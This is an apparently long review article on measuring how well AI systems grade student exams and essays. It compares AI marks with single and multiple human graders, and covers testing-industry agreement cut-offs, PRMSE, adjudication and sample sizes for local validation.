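After one round of further training on corrected answers, the data-mining grader accepted 35% of the answers in a test set. QWK was 0.88 on those answers and 0.54 on the rest. The average error was also about three times as large on the rejected answers, so the spread of scores does not fully explain the difference. But the test set had 131 answers, so the higher QWK is based on only 46. In one round on the school-science answers, QWK was 0.41 for the accepted answers and 0.33 for the rejected ones, so the filter did little to separate reliable grades from unreliable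 ones. The corrections came from existing grades, and no teacher used the system during the study.

### Coverage and staff time

Kortemeyer warns that 62.8% coverage does not mean that staff save 62.8% of their time. Checking a small feature of a diagram may take longer than checking a number, and a TA grading one item often needs to read the work around it.

Suppose a problem part has four rubric items and the AI keeps 80% of its decisions. If the rejected decisions are spread at random, the AI keeps all four on only 0.8⁴ ≈ 41% of the parts, and a TA has to open the other 59%. The share that TAs have to open is probably smaller in practice, because doubtful decisions tend to cluster. Kortemeyer and Nöhl found that high uncertainty was associated more with particular students than with particular items, possibly because of their handwriting. The 2026 filter refers whole parts, so its coverage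 better indicates how much TAs still have to read.

The answers left for human graders may also be harder or easier to grade than average. A cut-off on partial credit leaves them both the borderline answers, which take time, and the blank ones, which take a few seconds.

Cvengros and Kortemeyer estimate that TA grading of the 296 chemistry exams cost about $2,250. If the AI could handle half of the grading decisions, the cost would be $100 for the AI plus half of the TA cost, or about $1,225. This assumes that half of the decisions take half of the time. It also leaves out scanning, which cost the equivalent of $1,400 in their study because senior staff did it. With scanning included, AI-assisted grading would have cost more than TA grading alone, though many departments already scan their exams for other reasons. Appeals could add further costs.

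In the 2025 thermodynamics study, ten runs of the AI cost about $7 per exam, roughly what a TA was paid to mark it. At 50% coverage, the course would have paid for the AI on every exam and still needed TAs for half of the grading. Computing costs may now be lower, and the 2026 system needs only one run. But none of these studies timed the TAs grading the work the AI left to them, so the saving in staff time is unknown.

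## Studies with more than one human grader

The ETH studies compare the AI with a single recorded human grade for each piece of work. When the AI and the TA disagree, that comparison cannot show which one is wrong. To find out, researchers need a second, independent human grade, which also shows how much two people differ on the same answer.

### Whose mistake is it?

Suppose an AI and a TA each make the wrong decision on 5% of yes/no items, independently of each other. Both are right on 90.25% of the items (0.95 × 0.95) and both are wrong on another 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5%. A researcher who treats the TA's marks as correct would report an error rate of 9.5% for the AI, almost twice the true rate. Agreement would also be 90.5% if one of the two graders made no errors and the other erred on 9.5% of the items.

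TA errors distort precision and recall unevenly. Take 1,000 answers of which 100 are correct, an AI that never errs, and a TA who errs on 5% of correct and 5% of incorrect answers. The TA credits 95 of the correct answers and 45 of the 900 incorrect ones, 140 in all. The AI credits exactly the 100 correct answers. Its precision is 95/100 = 0.95, but its recall is only 95/140 = 0.68, because the TA's 45 undeserved credits look like answers that the AI missed. The same AI and TA produce these results at other base rates:

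| Answers that are really correct | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Specificity | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 90% | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.97 |

On a hard item, the flawless AI seems to miss a third of the correct answers. On an easy item, it seems to overlook a third of the wrong ones. A low recall on a hard item, or a low specificity on an easy one, may therefore say more about the TA than about the AI. (TA errors also flatten the regression line for total scores, as explained earlier.)

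If the AI and the TA make the same mistakes, the distortion goes the other way. Let e and f be their error rates and c the share of items on which both are wrong. Then

agreement = 1 − e − f + 2c

If the AI and the TA each have a 5% error rate, they agree 90.5% of the time when their errors are independent, 95% when half of the errors coincide, and 100% when all of them do. An AI that repeated all the TA's mistakes and made no others would have perfect precision and recall, and score better than the flawless AI in the table. Some shared errors are likely in practice. An ambiguous pen stroke can mislead both graders, and both will follow a rubric that contains an error. An AI trained on a course's past grades may also learn the TAs' habits.

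### The odd one out

When two TAs and an AI grade a yes/no item, either all three agree or one disagrees with the other two. If each independently errs on 5% of the items, each will disagree with the other two on 4.75% of them. The AI is wrong in 95% of the cases where it disagrees with both TAs, compared with half of the cases where it disagrees with a single TA and there is no second TA to compare.

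The share of items on which the AI is alone follows from the three rates of disagreement between pairs:

AI alone = (disagreement with TA 1 + disagreement with TA 2 − disagreement between the TAs) / 2

This formula is simple counting and does not assume that the errors are independent.

Chen and Wan (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Assign Partial Credit to Students' Explanations*, provide the data for such a count. Students in an introductory mechanics course at the University of Central Florida explained in words how they had solved three exam problems. Two people graded each explanation independently on three yes/no rubric items, without trying to reach a consensus. GPT-4o, in a version from May 2024, graded each explanation five times, and the researchers kept the most common result. Their published rates convert into these counts, with different people as graders A and B on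 each problem:

| Problem | Rubric decisions | AI alone | Grader A alone | Grader B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two water slides | 288 | 13 | 10 | 15 |
| Ball on a spring | 249 | 5 | 11 | 16 |
| Colliding boulders | 231 | 12 | 21 | 9 |
| **All** | 768 | 30 | 42 | 40 |

The AI differed from both human graders on 3.9% of the decisions, while a human grader differed from the other human and the AI on 5.3% on average. Results were similar for whole explanations, where graders agree only if all three decisions match. The two humans agreed on 70% to 74% of explanations, depending on the problem, and the AI agreed with one or the other human on 66% to 82%.

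On the spring problem, however, the AI at first withheld credit from students who had omitted the elastic energy term because it was zero. Chen and Wan looked at the answers on which the AI differed from both humans, added explanations to the rubric, and had the AI grade the same answers again. The number of decisions on which the AI was alone fell from 16 to 5. A similar revision for the boulder problem reduced it from 16 to 12. Before these changes, the AI was alone on 45 of the 768 decisions, slightly more than the average human. Whether it does better or worse than a person on this test therefore depends on the revisions, which the researchers did not try on new answers.

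The choice of human graders also affects the comparison. On the boulder problem, a grading assistant and an experienced instructor agreed on only 62% of the explanations. The researchers replaced the assistant's grades with a second experienced instructor's, and agreement rose to 70%. This made the comparison harder for the AI, but it also removed the grader most like a TA.

### Regrading past exams

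In spring 2024, Gobrecht, Tuma and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human subjectivity and error*, reported that their AI was more consistent than human experts. They took 1,600 short answers from past exams in 16 courses at IU International University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Four tutors regraded them without seeing the official grades, and so did an open-source language model that the researchers had trained on other graded exams from the same university. They then measured how far each new grade was from the official one, as a share of the maximum points:

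| | Tutors | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median difference | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Mean difference | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Correlation with the official grade | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Mean difference, without six courses | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Correlation, without six courses | 0.59 | 0.60 |

The last two rows leave out the six courses in which the tutor's grades were extremely far from the official ones. The AI was closer than the tutor to the official grade in 15 of the 16 courses, but without those six, its lead over the tutor in correlation with the official grades almost disappears.

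The comparison also favoured the AI. It had learned in training how the university's official graders award points, whereas the tutors had not yet graded exams in their assigned courses. Even without that advantage, an AI that predicts the typical grade for an answer will tend to come closer to the official grade than a second person does, because it adds no random error. The study therefore supports the claim that the AI imitated the official grading well, but it could not show that the AI's grades were more correct, because it used the official grades as the standard.

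On about one answer in twenty, either the tutor or the official grader gave full points and the other gave none.

### Replacing one of several graders

With more than two human graders, researchers can replace one with the AI and see whether the group agrees more or less. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, did this with 631 German answers from assessments in economics and medicine. Between two and five people had rated each answer, on a total of 103 criteria. When the best combination of model and prompt replaced one human, agreement stayed the same or rose on 91 of the criteria.

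Baumartz and colleagues tried 523 prompt configurations on 15 openly available models. With so many candidates, some will match the human ratings well by luck, so the best one will look better than it would on new answers unless it is chosen and tested on separate data. Also, if group agreement rises when the AI replaces a human, that human may have been the careful one. The researchers conclude that AI scores still need checking against human ratings.

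A second AI is a poor substitute for a second human grader. Baumartz and colleagues cite two studies in which language models agreed with each other more than human raters agreed among themselves, or more than the models agreed with humans. The models' agreement could mean that they are more accurate, but it could just as well mean that models trained on similar text make the same mistakes.

Studies can also average the grades of several graders. *Using AI Large Language Models for Grading in Education* (2024) compared the AI's grades with the mean grades of four graduate students at University College London, who each marked the same 90 AI-generated physics solutions. If the graders' errors are independent, averaging four grades cuts the error variance to a quarter. It does not remove a bias that all four share, and the paper warns that the human grade is not necessarily correct.

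### How far do physics graders differ?

Graders have more room to disagree on partial credit than on yes/no items. Earlier research summarised by Kortemeyer found that physics instructors differ in how much reasoning they expect students to show and in how readily they give the benefit of the doubt when a step is missing.

Slepkov and Shiell (2014), in *A comparison of integrated testlet and constructed-response question formats*, measured the effect on points in an introductory physics course at Trent University in Canada. The two authors, both experienced instructors, separately graded the written problems on the midterm without a shared rubric. Two paid senior undergraduates graded the final exam after a training session, with detailed rubrics for two of the new questions. Differences are in percentage points of the question's maximum, and a positive gap means that the first grader gave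 more:

| Question | Graders | Correlation | Average gap | Standard deviation of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midterm 1 | Instructors | 0.92 | −6 | 13 |
| Midterm 4 | Instructors | 0.87 | −1 | 17 |
| Final 5 | Students, with rubric | 0.90 | +15 | 16 |
| Final 7 | Students, with rubric | 0.88 | +9 | 11 |
| Final 6 | Students, no rubric | 0.79 | +15 | 17 |
| Final 8 | Students, no rubric | 0.88 | +1 | 17 |

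Every correlation is high, but one student grader gave 15 points more than the other on two of the questions. On question 6, the graders were 73 points apart on one student's answer. Slepkov and Shiell found that the detailed rubrics did not improve agreement, though two questions are too few to show that rubrics never help.

Over all six written questions on the final, including two repeated from the midterm, the gap averages 9 points. The 2026 AI's surplus on the thermodynamics exam was less than 3% of the maximum, so two human graders can easily differ more in leniency than that AI differed from the ETH TAs. But the ETH rubric was far more detailed, with points for individual steps, and two TAs using it might have differed much less than the Trent students did. Without a second set of TA grades, the AI's surplus can't be compared with the difference between TAs on that exam.

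Other recent results have the same gap. The AI that Pathak and colleagues tested on a quantum-mechanics exam reproduced 34 of 40 course grades exactly and missed the other six by one step on a nine-step scale. A second physicist might have matched 30 of the grades or all 40, so it is unclear how the AI compares with another human grader. Pathak and colleagues suggest independent second grading of a representative sample as a useful next step.

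### The testing industry's cut-offs

Companies that run large standardised tests have scored essays by computer since long before language models like GPT-4, and they have settled on rules for when a machine's agreement with humans is good enough. The usual source is a framework from 2012 by researchers at Educational Testing Service (ETS). As Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise them, the common cut-offs are:

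- **Agreement:** QWK, or the correlation, between machine and human scores is at least 0.70.
- **Degradation:** machine–human QWK is less than 0.10 below human–human QWK.
- **Standardised mean difference:** the gap between the machine's and the humans' average scores is less than 0.15 standard deviations.

The threshold is set at 0.70 because its square is about 0.5, which means the machine's scores account for roughly half of the variance in the human scores. An examiner who expects an AI to determine individual grades may find this standard surprisingly low.

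How demanding the rules are depends on how well the humans agree. If grading errors are independent, the correlation between the AI and one human is the AI's correlation with the true score, multiplied by the square root of the human–human correlation. This gives the correlation with the true score that an AI needs in order to pass each rule (using correlations in place of QWK):

| Human–human correlation | To match a second human | To stay within 0.10 | To reach 0.70 |
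|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.47 | Impossible |
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

When the human graders are unreliable, an AI whose grades barely track answer quality can pass the degradation rule but fail the 0.70 rule. The degradation rule is the stricter of the two when the graders are very reliable. The rules work best together, but even a perfect AI would fail the 0.70 rule if the human–human correlation were below 0.49.

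Some of the ETH results might exceed the cap on the mean difference. On the thermodynamics exam, the 2026 AI gave about 1.8 points more than the TAs on average, so it would pass only if the totals had a standard deviation above 12 points. On the calculus exam, GPT-5 gave 0.54 points more, so the standard deviation would have to exceed 3.6 points.

The GPT-4o grades in Chen and Wan's study easily meet the QWK rules. QWK was 0.88 to 0.91 between the AI and the humans, and 0.83 to 0.91 between the humans themselves. But the AI's grading differed from both humans' on 8% to 17% of the explanations. An AI can therefore meet these rules comfortably and still give many students a questionable grade.

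The numerical cut-offs for agreement in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring* are easier to copy than its other requirements. Williamson, Xi and Breyer also want evidence that the scoring suits the purpose of the test, that the scores relate to independent measures of ability, that they are consistent across tasks and test forms, and that the consequences for different groups of students are acceptable.

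### The cut-offs in use in Texas

Texas applies the rules to its state reading and language tests, which produced 9.69 million written responses in spring 2024. An automated engine scored all of them, and humans supplied the final score for about 28%. Some of these were chosen at random, and the engine had flagged the others as unusual or scored them with low confidence. The engine is trained on human scores for each question and predates the current use of general-purpose language models in grading.

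According to the Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration*, the contractor flagged a question if the engine's exact agreement with the final human score was more than 5.25 percentage points below human–human agreement, if its QWK was more than 0.10 below the human–human QWK, or if the average scores differed by more than 0.15 standard deviations. For the combined essay scores, the contractor required a QWK of at least 0.70. Every question met the criteria on the random sample.

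This comparison favors the engine in one respect. The human–human figure compares two single readings, each with its own errors, while the engine's figure compares its scores with a final score for which an expert has settled some of the disagreements. That final score should contain fewer errors, so the engine can agree with it more often than two readers agree with each other, even if the engine is no more accurate than either reader.

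### Is matching a human good enough?

Agreement between two TAs is a sensible benchmark for deciding whether an AI could stand in for one of them, but it doesn't show whether either TA grades well. If the TAs often disagree, an AI that agrees with them as often as they agree with each other has met only a low standard.

*Using PRMSE to evaluate automated scoring systems* (Loukina, Madnani and colleagues, 2020) demonstrated the problem with simulated data, in which the true scores are known. The simulation had 10,000 true scores, 200 human raters of varying quality and 25 scoring systems. One good system was compared with pairs of raters, and its scores correlated with the pair's average at 0.69 when the raters were poor and 0.86 when they were good, although the system's scores were the same each time. Poor raters correlated with each other at only 0.40 and good ones at 0.80, so the system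 appeared to exceed human agreement by about 0.3 with the poor raters and about 0.05 with the good ones.

They recommend the proportional reduction in mean squared error (PRMSE), mentioned earlier, which estimates how close the AI's scores are to the true scores. With two independent TA grades per answer, the calculation has two steps:

TA error variance = (mean squared difference between the two TAs) / 2

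PRMSE = 1 − (mean squared difference between AI and TA − TA error variance) / (variance of TA scores − TA error variance)

A value of 1 means that the AI always gives the true score, and 0 means that it does no better than giving every student the class average. Two invented exams show how different the verdict can be:

| | Unreliable TAs | Reliable TAs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of TA scores | 100 | 100 |
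| Mean squared difference between two TAs | 100 | 20 |
| TA error variance | 50 | 10 |
| Mean squared difference between AI and TA | 90 | 25 |
| PRMSE of the AI | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| PRMSE of one TA | 0.00 | 0.89 |

On the exam with unreliable TAs, the AI's grades are poor, even though they agree with a TA's grades more closely than a second TA's would. The AI grades well on the other exam, where a second TA would agree with the first more closely than the AI does. In the simulation, PRMSE for the same system stayed between 0.76 and 0.82, close to the true value of 0.80, whichever raters Loukina and colleagues used, while R² ranged from 0.43 to 0.71.

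Estimating PRMSE requires many double-graded answers. Loukina and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 answers with two human scores, or perhaps 500 if the humans correlate above 0.65. With only 100 answers and poor raters, some estimates came out near 1.6, although the true value cannot exceed 1. The ETH exams had between 252 and 342 usable scripts, so even grading all of them twice would fall short of these numbers.

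The method also assumes that human errors are random and unrelated to the answer, and that different raters score different sets of answers. The ETH chemistry exam would not meet the last assumption because it had one TA per question. Comparing two such TAs would mix a constant difference in strictness with random mistakes.

There is no accepted cut-off for PRMSE either. Casabianca and colleagues report an item with a QWK of 0.86 and almost no difference in averages, but a PRMSE of only 0.25. By the formulas above, such a QWK implies a PRMSE of at least 0.43, so these figures cannot all describe the same answers. Either the estimates came from different sets of scores, or the raters' errors did not meet the method's assumptions. An examiner should be wary of a PRMSE that contradicts the simpler measures, and Loukina and colleagues themselves advise using it alongside them.

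A deeper limitation of PRMSE is that its true score is an average of human judgments. PRMSE corrects for individual graders' careless errors but not for a mistake that nearly all of them would make. If most graders would read a student's "Tl" as "Ti", the true score for that answer is wrong, and an AI that reads the symbol correctly is penalized.

### Settling disputed grades

When graders disagree, someone has to reread the answer to find out who was right, which testing organisations call adjudication. In Texas, a second person reads a quarter of the short answers that go to human scoring, and an expert decides whenever the two scores differ. Two people read every essay that goes to human scoring, and an expert decides if their scores for either ideas or conventions differ by more than one point. Neither reader sees the engine's score.

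In the ETH thermodynamics course, by contrast, the third TA reviewed a student's work when the student might have to repeat the semester, not when graders disagreed.

Regrading only the items on which the AI and the TA disagree overstates the AI's accuracy, because it misses the errors they share. In the example with independent errors of 5%, they disagree on 9.5% of the items. A flawless adjudicator would find the AI right on half of these, so its measured accuracy would be 90.5% + 4.75% = 95.25%, close to the actual 95%. But if half of the errors coincide, they disagree on only 5% of the items. The AI is again right on half of these, and its measured accuracy rises to 97.5% although it makes as many mistakes as before. If all of the errors coincide, there are no disagreements to regrade, and the AI's measured accuracy is 100%.

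The adjudicator therefore also needs a random sample of items on which the AI and the TA agree. This sample need not be large. If the sample contains 200 items and none has a mistake, we can be 95% confident that the error rate among all agreed items is below about 1.5%. The adjudicator should see the disputed and agreed items mixed, without knowing which grade came from the AI. An adjudicator who knows that an item is disputed will look harder for a mistake, and knowing which grade is the AI's may lead them to favour one side.

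Rescoring on request is a much less reliable guide. Schools in Dallas asked for thousands of the Texas tests to be scored again, and about a third of the scores went up. The Longview News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* reports that at one high school, 22 of 59 resubmitted tests received higher scores, and seven students moved from failing to passing the English exam. Some students no longer had to take remedial English as a result. But because the schools chose which tests to resubmit, the one-third figure can't be used to estimate how often the original scores were too low or too high.

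Adjudication can also improve the grades themselves. Gobrecht and colleagues suggest leaving the grading to humans at first, having an AI grade the same work in the background, and asking a human to look again where the two grades are far apart. The university could then count how often this second look changes the grade. Chen and Wan tested a way to choose cases for review when the AI does the grading. They ran the AI five times on each explanation and looked for those where its grades varied. Reviewing the 10% to 15% with the most variation caught about 40% of the grades that differed from both humans' and missed the rest. Curtis, in *Artificial Intelligence Makes the Grade*, puts the review time at 15 to 20 minutes per 100 answers, compared with two or three hours for grading them all.

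Some disagreements between the AI and the TA have no correct answer until the instructor makes a rule. If the rubric doesn't mention units, the TA may accept a result without them and the AI may reject it, though neither has misread anything. Kortemeyer regards such decisions as the instructor's job. The instructor's rule then applies to every student who left out the units, including those whose grades the AI and the TA had agreed on.

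## Results across courses, models and institutions

In studies from 2026, agreement between AI and human grades varied by question type, by university, and from quiz to quiz within the same course. Instructors may also have different rules about missing units, so an AI whose grades matched one instructor's could be wrong about some students in another instructor's course.

### Ten questions and 890 results

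A meta-analysis fits one statistical model to the results of many studies. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, did this with 890 QWK values from eight studies of language models. All eight used the same ten short-answer questions for schoolchildren, five on science and five on reading passages. Each combination of model, training method and prompt supplied ten values, one per question. The analysis allows for the fact that results from the same study, model or training method tend to be alike. Its main estimates are:

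| Comparison | Effect on agreement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading question instead of science question | −0.21 | −0.37 to −0.03 |
| GPT-style model instead of an encoder | −0.37 | −0.58 to −0.14 |
| Larger model | +0.06 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Higher agreement between human raters | 0.00 | −0.27 to 0.28 |

(GPT-style models predict each word from the words before it. Encoders, such as BERT, read a text in both directions.)

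The effect sizes are easy to misread because they come from a transformed scale, z = ½ ln[(1 + QWK) / (1 − QWK)]. The abstract reports that GPT-style models are 0.37 behind in agreement, but QWK drops by that much only if it starts at 0. The same effect lowers a QWK of 0.75 to about 0.52, a drop of 0.22. Hardy advises readers to rely only on the direction of the effects.

It is doubtful even whether GPT-style models do worse than encoders. According to the published counts, all 320 encoder results came from models that were fine-tuned (trained further) on human-graded answers, while about six in seven of the 570 GPT-style results came from prompting alone. The GPT-style models may have done worse mainly because most of them had no such training. When Hardy left out two studies with some suspicious results, the interval for the GPT-style models' disadvantage included zero in eight of nine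 versions of the analysis. The disadvantage on reading questions remained in all nine.

Human raters agreed most on the question that was hardest for the models, which asked for one character trait of a girl named Rose and a supporting detail from the story. QWK was 0.97 between humans, 0.73 for the best model and 0.50 for GPT-4. Hardy found that models often accepted "frustrated" (a passing emotion) or "helping" (an action) as traits, and that more detailed instructions made little difference. Across all ten questions, agreement between humans did not predict the models' agreement with humans, but the interval is wide enough that a moderate relationship in either direction remains possible.

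The newest OpenAI model in the analysis is GPT-4.1 mini, from 2025, so the QWK values do not describe current systems. Of 75 studies that tested such models on these questions, 65 either used a measure other than QWK or left out some of the questions. Hardy suspects that many of the researchers did this to hide poor results.

### Three universities and the same three models

In March 2026, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026), in *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, had three models mark 761 psychology assignments from Cambridge, Manchester Metropolitan University and Nottingham. UK universities mark such work out of 100, with a first-class mark starting at 70. The researchers chose a prompt for each model using 153 of the assignments and tested it on the other 608:

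| University | Model | QWK | Mean absolute error | AI's mean minus human mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | GPT-5.4 | 0.61 | 5.0 | −2.6 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 6.3 | −4.2 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 5.1 | −1.1 |
| Nottingham | GPT-5.4 | 0.35 | 5.7 | −2.9 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 5.9 | −3.7 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.38 | 5.1 | −0.8 |
| Manchester Met | GPT-5.4 | 0.28 | 8.5 | −2.8 |
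| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.33 | 8.3 | −3.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Flash | 0.32 | 8.6 | −1.8 |

GPT-5.4 had the highest QWK at Cambridge and the lowest at the other two universities. This reversal could be due to chance, because the Cambridge test set had only 106 assignments. GPT-5.4's rank correlation with the human marks there was 0.67, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.55 to 0.76, which includes the values for both other models. But chance alone would very rarely produce a difference as large as the one between Cambridge and Manchester Met, where GPT-5.4's rank correlation was 0.34.

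For the average of the three models, the mean absolute error was 3.1 marks larger at Manchester Met than at Cambridge. The mix of marks explained only 0.4 marks of that gap, even though more than half of Cambridge's marks were in the 60s, where the models made the smallest errors. Corsi and colleagues estimated this by calculating what the gap would be if both universities had the same share of marks in each degree class. Among assignments with marks in the 60s, the error was 5.4 marks at Manchester Met and 2.4 at Cambridge.

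The other 2.7 marks could come from the assignments, from the students' writing or from less consistent human marking at Manchester Met. Each assignment had only one official mark, so the study cannot separate these causes. Whatever the cause, an examiner at Manchester Met who had relied on the Cambridge result would have expected much better agreement.

All three models compressed the scale severely. The slopes of AI marks on human marks were between 0.25 and 0.30, so two assignments 10 marks apart under human marking were typically only 2.5 to 3 marks apart under AI marking. Errors in the human marks also flatten the slope, but probably not this much. Corsi and colleagues cite correlations between markers as low as 0.47 for compulsory psychology units, and even with human marks that unreliable, an unbiased AI would have a slope of about 0.47.

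The models also seemed to make the same mistakes. After allowing for the human mark, the correlations between their errors were 0.74 to 0.78, and averaging the three did no better than the best single model. Corsi and colleagues conclude that agreement between models is not evidence that a mark is right. But their data cannot fully establish that the models made the shared errors, because if a human marker misjudges an assignment and all three models judge it correctly, all three will appear to be wrong in the same direction.

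Advice about prompts didn't transfer well either. Including the full marking rubric in the prompt helped none of the three models on the psychology assignments and increased Gemini's average error by 1.3 marks. In *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models*, a study of short command-line answers, adding the rubric improved agreement for all four models. A rubric for a Linux command can list the acceptable answers and the deduction for each common error, which an essay rubric can't do.

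### Results that depend on the measure

Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, worried about systematic bias that an average error would not reveal. They tested five models on physics questions, essays and plots, and reported both the size of the errors and the rank correlation with human marks. Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, did something similar for a discrete-mathematics exam taken by 28 students, with a strict prompt and a more generous one. In both studies, as in the psychology study, the two kinds of measure could disagree about the same change:

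| Work | What changed | Average error | Other measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics essays, average of five models | Added five scripts with their marks as examples | 13.4 → 3.2 marks out of 100 | Rank correlation 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Mathematics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Generous prompt instead of strict | 12.7 → 8.0 points | Correlation 0.58 → 0.34 |
| Psychology assignments, Claude | Stretched the marks to match the human spread | 6.7 → 7.6 marks | QWK 0.46 → 0.49 |
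| Physics questions, average of five models | Supplied a false solution instead of none | 13% → 32% of the available marks | Rank correlation 0.85 → 0.77 |

The models' average error on the essays was low, but giving every script the average human mark would have produced an even lower one. Five people marked each script, with a standard deviation of about 6 marks and almost no agreement on which scripts were better. Their averages would differ between scripts by only about 3 marks, so giving every script the same mark would produce an average error of roughly 2.3. The models learned from the examples where marks usually fall, but there is no sign that they learned to recognise a good essay.

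The essays were a hard test of that ability, because the average correlation between two human markers was only 0.05. Even a grader that always identified an essay's true quality would have correlated at about 0.5 with the average of five such markers, and possibly much less.

The mathematics exam has a similar problem. The best AI had a root mean squared error of 10.7 points. The published error measures imply that the human totals spanned about 30 points, so if those totals were roughly normally distributed, giving all 28 students the class average would have produced an error of about 7.5 points.

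The best model also depended on the measure. ChatGPT 5.5 Thinking had the smallest average error on individual questions, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest on exam totals, both with the generous prompt. With the strict prompt, Gemini had the highest correlation on totals. With only 28 students, the 95% intervals for Gemini's correlations run from about 0.26 to 0.78 with the strict prompt and from about −0.04 to 0.63 with the generous one. These intervals overlap, so the generous prompt may not have harmed Gemini's ranking of students.

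On the Linux exam, the choice of measure affects how close the AI seems to a human grader. With the rubric, Gemini 3.0 Pro had an intraclass correlation of 0.89 with the instructors' consensus, not far below the 0.95 among the three instructors. But its average error was 0.10 points per question, more than three times the 0.03 difference between two instructors.

The false solutions in the last row of the table show how a correlation can miss a systematic error. Yeadon and colleagues changed the correct solutions slightly, for example by reversing a sign or multiplying by ten, and told the models to mark against them. On five multi-mark questions, all five models gave zero to an answer that the human markers had given full marks. A mistake in an answer key could therefore cost a whole class points while the ranking of answers stayed mostly intact. (The answers to these questions came from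 older AI models, not from students.)

### Is the AI harsh or lenient?

The average differences in the studies so far point both ways:

| Work | AI's average minus the human average |
|---|---|
| Physics essays, no examples | −14 marks out of 100 |
| Physics essays, with examples | −2 marks out of 100 |
| Physics plots | −4.6% of the maximum |
| Psychology assignments | −0.8 to −4.2 marks out of 100 |
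| Calculus quizzes at Irvine | −0.40 points per answer |
| Linux exam | −0.01 to −0.09 points per question |
| ETH chemistry exam, 2025 | −0.08 points per part |
| ETH calculus exam, 2025 | +0.54 points in total |
| ETH thermodynamics exam, 2026 system | about +1.8 points in total |

The AI grades here are more often harsh than lenient, but not often enough to assume harshness. The size of the gap also depends heavily on the instructions, as the two rows for the physics essays show. Sapkota and Murshed report no signed differences, so their study cannot establish whether the AI grades were harsher or more lenient, although they added the generous prompt because the strict one seemed to deduct too much.

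Even at Irvine, the direction of the gap varied between quizzes. The AI gave lower grades than the TAs on nine of the ten quizzes that Yu and colleagues compared, by 0.05 to 0.71 points per answer, and higher grades on the other, by 0.23 points. The overall gap was −0.40 points, and with 3,945 answers the usual formula gives a narrow 95% interval of −0.44 to −0.36. That interval describes the average over those ten quizzes, but an instructor planning the next quiz also needs to know how much quizzes differ. If the ten are typical, the average gap on a new quiz would have a 95% range of about −1.0 to +0.3.

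The AI may have seemed harsher at Irvine partly because it used an adapted version of the TAs' rubric. When independent reviewers scored 3,851 answers with the adapted version, the differences between their scores and the AI's centred on zero. But the reviewers were checking the AI's output at the same time, which may have drawn their scores towards the AI's.

### Validating in a new course

To validate AI grades locally, the examiner first settles on a model, a prompt and a rubric. If they change any of these after seeing the results, they need to test the final version on new work. The examiner then selects students at random, rather than using volunteers or choosing scripts that are easy to read. Two TAs grade the selected students' work independently, without seeing the AI's grades.

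Suppose the AI is right on 95 of 100 decisions. The Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for the true rate:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

Here p is the observed rate, 0.95, and n is the sample size, 100. The interval runs from 0.89 to 0.98, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. Other sample sizes give:

| Result | Rate | 95% interval |
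|---|---|---|
| 95 of 100 decisions right | 0.95 | 0.89 to 0.98 |
| 380 of 400 decisions right | 0.95 | 0.92 to 0.97 |
| 9 of 10 wrong answers recognised | 0.90 | 0.60 to 0.98 |
| 90 of 100 wrong answers recognised | 0.90 | 0.83 to 0.94 |

The third row is typical of an easy exam. If 90% of answers are correct, a random sample of 100 contains only about ten wrong ones, far too few to estimate specificity. Getting 100 wrong answers would take a sample of about 1,000.

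An examiner can save some work by sampling more heavily from the answers the AI rejected, but then has to weight the results by group size. Say the AI credited 9,000 answers and rejected 1,000. TAs check 200 from each group and agree with 194 of the credits and 140 of the rejections. Scaling each sample up to its full group gives 8,730 true positives, 270 false positives, 700 true negatives and 300 false negatives, so accuracy is 0.94 and specificity is 0.72. Without the weights, the same 400 answers would give an accuracy of 0.84 and a specificity of 0.96.

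This design gives a good estimate of how often the AI's rejections are right, with an interval of 0.63 to 0.76. Its estimate of specificity is much less precise, roughly 0.55 to 0.85, because the estimate of 270 over-credits comes from only six answers. TAs would have to check more of the answers that the AI credited to estimate over-credit more precisely.

### Why 100 items may not count as 100

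The Wilson formula assumes that grading decisions are independent. Decisions about the same student's answers are not, since bad handwriting or an early slip can affect many of them. On the Linux exam, some students created a file with an unexpected name and then correctly used that name in later questions. The models graded each question separately and marked these later answers down, so one harmless choice could produce several grading errors.

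If each student contributes m items and the AI's errors on two items from the same student have a correlation of ρ, then n items are worth only about

n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. With 20 items from each of five students and a correlation of 0.1, the 100 items are worth about 34. The interval for 95% agreement widens from 0.89–0.98 to about 0.82–0.99. One item from each of 100 students would avoid the problem, although TAs would then have to open 100 scripts.

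Examiners can use a bootstrap to estimate confidence intervals for QWK, slopes and other measures that lack a simple interval formula. A computer repeatedly draws students at random from the sample, with replacement, and recalculates the measure each time. Each draw has to include all of a student's items, or the interval will be too narrow.

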